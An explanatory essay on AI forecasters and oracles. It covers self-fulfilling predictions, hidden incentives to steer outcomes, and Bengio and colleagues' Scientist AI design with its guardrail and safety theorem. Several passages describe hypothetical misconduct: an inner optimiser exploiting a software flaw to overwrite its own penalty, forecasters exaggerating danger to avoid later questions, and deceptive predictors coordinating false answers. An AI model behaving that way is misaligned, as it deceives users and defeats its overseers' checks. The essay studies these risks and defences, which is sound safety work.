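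A developer may also restore the incentive, without an inner optimiser, by choosing which version of a network to keep. If she lets several versions publish forecasts and keeps the one with the lowest penalty, her comparison includes the forecasts' effects on events, which the individual corrections left out. The readers who chose between two newspapers by their records made the same kind of comparison.

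David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this kind of effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it will later receive. In one test, a learner could accept a worse result now to improve its situation at the next step, although its designers wanted it to consider only the present step. An outer layer of training that selected among learners by performance could lead them to make this sacrifice, and some reinforcement learners made it without the outer layer. Krueger and his colleagues eliminated the problem in their tests by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the situation it had created. The tests used toy environments, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is in large systems.

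### Valuing the recorded penalty

Wei Dai raised a different objection in a comment on *Partial Agency*. Suppose training produces an inner optimiser that values a low number in the memory location that stores its penalty. It will answer many kinds of questions well, because good answers are usually the easiest way to keep that number low. But if it learns enough about the computer, it might output a string that exploits a software flaw to overwrite the penalty or the recorded answer. It could do this while caring only about the present question, so a forecaster that never plans for later questions may still change the world to fit its answer.

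The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that he would be very surprised to see this. He expects inner optimisers to have aims that are simple and easy to specify in terms of their inputs, as pain is for an animal. Aiming to change a memory location requires a complicated model of the computer, much as aiming to spread one's DNA requires knowledge of genetics. He made an exception for deceptive systems, which he treats as a separate problem.

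Wei Dai answered that simpler aims would score worse if the training questions were varied enough, so continued training might eventually favour an aim directed at the memory location. Errors in the records give one reason to expect this. If 10 of 1,000 recorded answers are wrong, a forecaster that is certain of the truth gets a Brier penalty of 1 on each of those 10. A forecaster that predicts what the records say, including the mistakes, can avoid these penalties. Another commenter suggested that an aim could also shift after training. A system that at first values accurate answers might notice that they always match the contents of a certain memory location and start valuing those contents instead.

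Demski thought Hubinger was probably right about what would happen, but he accepted Wei Dai's distinction between considering only the present question and changing predictions to fit the world, never the world to fit predictions. The first may be a weaker condition. Neither side offered an experiment. They disagree about whether training would stop at a simple aim that works well or continue until it found a complicated one that works slightly better.

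### One training record, several forecasters

Even a complete record of a forecaster's answers in training may not reveal what it will do once people read them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers an oracle trained on historical data, which contain no case in which its own forecast affected the outcome. Suppose the data come from banks like the one in the running example, and nobody published forecasts about them. Four forecasters with different policies would then give the same answers in training:

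| policy | forecast in training | forecast published to depositors |
|---|---|---|
| estimate the chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| give a forecast that will be correct once published | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| minimise the expected penalty for this forecast | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| minimise the total expected penalty for this and later forecasts | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The last forecaster expects five more questions if the bank survives, each with an expected penalty of 0.24, and none if the bank fails. It therefore exaggerates the danger to avoid those questions. A forecaster that maximised its total number of correct answers would have the opposite preference, because each additional easy question would be likely to raise its total. All of these policies have the same penalty on the historical data, so the training score can't distinguish them.

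Policies can also differ in when they assess accuracy. One forecaster may try to give the best forecast it can at the time, while another tries to make its forecast match the eventual outcome. They behave identically in training, where neither can do anything after answering. If both can later influence the bank, only the second has a reason to do so.

A forecaster that cares only about the present question may even help its copies with theirs. Suppose it treats its own choice as evidence of what similar forecasters choose, as evidential decision theory recommends. If it distorts its forecast to make their questions easier, it expects that they have done the same for it. It may therefore accept a small loss on the current forecast in exchange for the manipulation it expects from them.

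*Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives one reason to expect honest forecasts by default. Every policy has to estimate the probability of a run, but a score-maximising policy must also work out which report would score best. Under a proper scoring rule, that extra calculation never improves the answer in training, so a network may learn the simpler policy of reporting its estimate. According to a reply to a commenter on the post, forecasters that consider each question separately are probably also the default, but nothing in the training favours them, and there is no established way to check that one has appeared. Simplicity also doesn't settle whether an honest forecaster would publish 0.30 or 0.40, since both are honest answers to slightly different questions.

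### A predictor designed to have no stake

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a way to train a predictor that is unlikely to develop any preferences. They call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. It can still predict how people will react to its answers and what liars and schemers will do, but it doesn't choose answers for their effects.

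The Scientist AI design trains the predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior. To define this posterior, the designers give each of a broad range of possible causal models of the world an initial weight, higher for simpler models. They then reweight the models by how well they explain a fixed set of data. This gives a probability for every statement the predictor might have to judge, though nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because no preference about the future enters into it. It can still be wrong if the data are poor or the initial weights are bad.

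The data need special preparation, because a system that learns to continue human writing may also learn to imitate human aims such as self-preservation. The preparation turns most text into a record that someone said it. For example, "the chairman said on Monday that the bank was sound" enters the data as a fact, while "the bank is sound" remains a hypothesis that may help explain why he said it. Only measurements, computed results and proven statements enter as plain facts. If someone later asks whether the bank is sound, the predictor should estimate whether it is, not what a chairman would say.

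Bengio and colleagues list what this preparation must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also assume that plain factual statements will keep their intended meaning in subjects where almost all the data are things people have said. They support this by arguing that a single fact about the world often explains many separate reports, so a predictor that represents the fact can compress the data better. If the assumption fails, the predictor may answer "is the bank sound?" as the bank's chairman would, even if that answer is false.

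### Training that ignores consequences

The central requirement is that training be "consequence-invariant". Informally, nothing in the training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause, or what anyone expects or wants them to cause. This rules out reinforcement learning based on the results of its forecasts and choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. If a forecast it makes in January contributes to a bank run, the developers can include the bank run in later training data as another fact to explain.

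The formal version uses rearrangements of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and match each future with one that was equally probable under the initial weights. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same probabilities when the question is rearranged this way. The posterior passes this test because the data all concern the past. A predictor that answers 0.5 to everything also passes, so the test measures neutrality rather than accuracy.

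In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a line. Its chance of moving right at each step equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is correct once published, so a forecaster could steer the marker to position 10 without making a false statement. It would forecast a 0.75 chance of moving right whenever the marker was left of 10, and a 0.25 chance whenever it was right of 10.

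Consequence-invariance rules out this policy. With suitable initial weights, swapping left and right is an allowed rearrangement, so the forecast probability of moving right from position 5 must equal that of moving left from position −5. But the steering forecaster gives 0.75 for moving right from 5 and 0.25 for moving left from −5.

Even with this protection, a forecaster could still steer the marker towards zero, which stays in the same place when left and right are swapped. It could also steer towards 10 or −10, whichever side the marker is on, provided it treats the two sides alike. The bank case is harder because a run and an ordinary month aren't mirror images. Bengio and colleagues note that the allowed rearrangements must preserve the logic of the whole world and usually can't just swap an event with its absence. The formal test may therefore have little direct bearing on a preference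 for bank runs. The test also applies to the training process, where they concede that it is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relationship to the informal requirement for future work.

### Choosing what to publish

Scientist AI separates predicting from publishing. Ordinary software, which Bengio and colleagues call a scaffold, can ask the predictor how probable a run would be if the newspaper published nothing, if it published 0.35, and if it published 0.40, instead of asking for a single probability. The correct answers are 0.30, 0.3875 and 0.40, respectively. Each question has only one correct answer, so the predictor doesn't have to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. The scaffold looks for a forecast that would remain correct after publication, so it chooses 0.40.

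On the cubic curve, where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all be correct, people must give the scaffold an explicit rule for choosing, such as publishing the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm, which would be 10 per cent. If no forecast would be correct, as with Alice's strict boss, the scaffold can publish one that comes close. The design allows this steering because anyone auditing the software can see the rule.

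The scaffold also includes a guardrail that can withhold an answer. People first specify a harmful event, *H*. The predictor estimates the probability of *H* with and without the answer, and the guardrail compares the log-odds, defined as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by at least a chosen threshold, the system returns "no prediction".

Suppose *H* is a bank run, and publishing a forecast of 0.40 raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.40, an increase of 0.44 in log-odds. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 would withhold the forecast, while one with a threshold of 0.5 would release it. The second guardrail would still block an answer that raised the risk of some other harm from one in a million to two in a million, because doubling a small probability adds about 0.69 to the log-odds. The same threshold can therefore block a tiny absolute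 increase in the probability of a rare harm while allowing a much larger one for a common harm.

Withholding answers must also be the safe option, and Bengio and colleagues exclude cases in which a missing answer could do harm. Limiting the effect of each answer does not necessarily limit their combined effect. If 50 answers each add 0.09 to the log-odds of a harm that began at one in a thousand, and these effects add up, its probability rises to about 8 per cent. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would release all 50. The designers therefore need to limit the total risk as well, and Bengio and colleagues assume that the guardrail would do so if it used the posterior's own probabilities.

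### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

The guardrail relies on the predictor's estimates of harm, so a predictor that consistently underestimates harm could disable it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* above an acceptable limit, compared with always withholding answers. They measure this increase with the posterior's probabilities, not the unknown true ones, so if the data contain no evidence of a hazard, a predictor that overlooks it does not count as dangerous.

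A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe under these assumptions, but real training stops short of that. The paper's main theorem, numbered 5.26, therefore concerns imperfect predictors. It divides all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. It then bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor by step *t*:

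$$\Pr(\text{dangerous at step } t) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the parameters are random, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion in each band is dangerous at the start, and training multiplies the share by no more than 1,000, the predictor at any given step has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous.

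The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> times the initial share, which is at most *R*<sub>shell</sub>. Training may move predictors between bands, but the same limit holds in every band, so it also holds for the average. The theorem also requires that training never produce a kind of predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start.

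The bands matter because dangerous predictors could be rare overall and still common among accurate ones. Nearly all networks with random parameters predict badly. If half of the accurate ones were dangerous, a random network would almost never be dangerous, but an accurate network found by training would have about an even chance of being dangerous. The theorem therefore requires dangerous predictors to be rare even among predictors with the same low loss.

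Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot, and *H* is severe harm to 100 users who were initially healthy. Suppose this harm would require the predictor to miss the danger in 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

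They also give a geometric version, which represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension per question. Suppose there are a million questions, of which 10,000 are critical to *H*, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. On average, 1 per cent of the squared error falls on the critical questions. The chance that at least 10 per cent falls on them is less than 10<sup>−31,000</sup>.

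These figures depend almost entirely on the assumption that a network's errors on different messages are independent. A network judges similar messages with many of the same parameters, so one faulty feature could make it miss the danger in all 10,000. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band had that feature, the dangerous share would be 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure for the chatbot is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that the geometric argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where a network can change a lot without affecting its loss. But they don't show that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small for any particular harm.

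They argue that *C*<sub>bad</sub> is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training might still favour such predictors by accident, if they shared some feature that helps a network learn. Researchers could check this by comparing predictors with similar losses and testing whether such features predict harmful errors. They could also search a band for dangerous predictors, and finding many would refute the claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small. Finding none would prove much less, especially as random starting parameters would rarely yield an accurate predictor.

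### Inner optimisers and hidden knowledge

An inner optimiser is the most serious challenge to this argument. Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the errors doesn't matter. They argue that an inner optimiser with a harmful goal would still have to give many coordinated false answers, and that predictors which do this would have to be rare among those with the same loss. But a small structure in the network could coordinate the answers by computing which false answer would help in each case, so the number of answers is weak evidence that the structure is rare. Demski's observation that corrections may keep strengthening such a structure is also relevant to *C*<sub>bad</sub>, but less so here because consequence-invariant training removes the reward for later effects.

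The design makes such a structure harder to hide. Training includes questions about harm, so false answers to them increase the loss. For difficult questions, another component proposes intermediate statements, and the predictor has to assign them probabilities that are consistent with one another. A false conclusion would then need false steps consistent with everything else. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might still hold beliefs that it can't or doesn't express in words, and they consider this problem only partly solved.

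They also offer a simpler result that doesn't depend on *C*<sub>bad</sub> being small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so its behaviour behind the guardrail approaches that of an ideal honest predictor. This result offers no protection at any particular stage before the limit, and it assumes that training converges on the posterior for the questions people will ask.

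### Is the predictor an expected-utility maximiser?

The predictor in this design maximises expected utility only in the trivial sense that we could assign it a utility of 1 for writing down the posterior probability and 0 for writing anything else. A pocket calculator does the same if we assign it a utility of 1 for displaying the right sum. The predictor's utility depends only on what it writes, so nothing that happens afterwards can change it. The predictor also wouldn't give up anything for more data, because its target is the posterior for the data it already has. It is indifferent to steering and to information, but this is because it has no choices to make about the world.

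A developer can build a real maximiser around the predictor. For example, she could write software that gets the chance of rain from the predictor and then decides, like the walker, whether to take an umbrella. This software would have a reason to seek a better forecast, so the combined system isn't indifferent to information even though the predictor inside it is. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent when its predictor is not. They argue that many useful systems will need to search, experiment and use tools, and they assign those activities to the scaffold, whose aims people can inspect. The scaffold might take proposals from an untrusted agent and use the predictor only to veto the risky ones. Their theorem doesn't establish that such systems are safe.

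The stake in being right can return in the same way. Suppose the newspaper's owner writes software to minimise the expected Brier penalty. The software queries the predictor about what would happen after each possible forecast, receives honest answers, and publishes 0.35, even though those answers show it is too low. An auditor could find the cause in the owner's code. If the owner then retrained the predictor by rewarding answers that had led to low penalties, the incentive to steer would enter the predictor's own training, and the theorem's assumptions would no longer hold.
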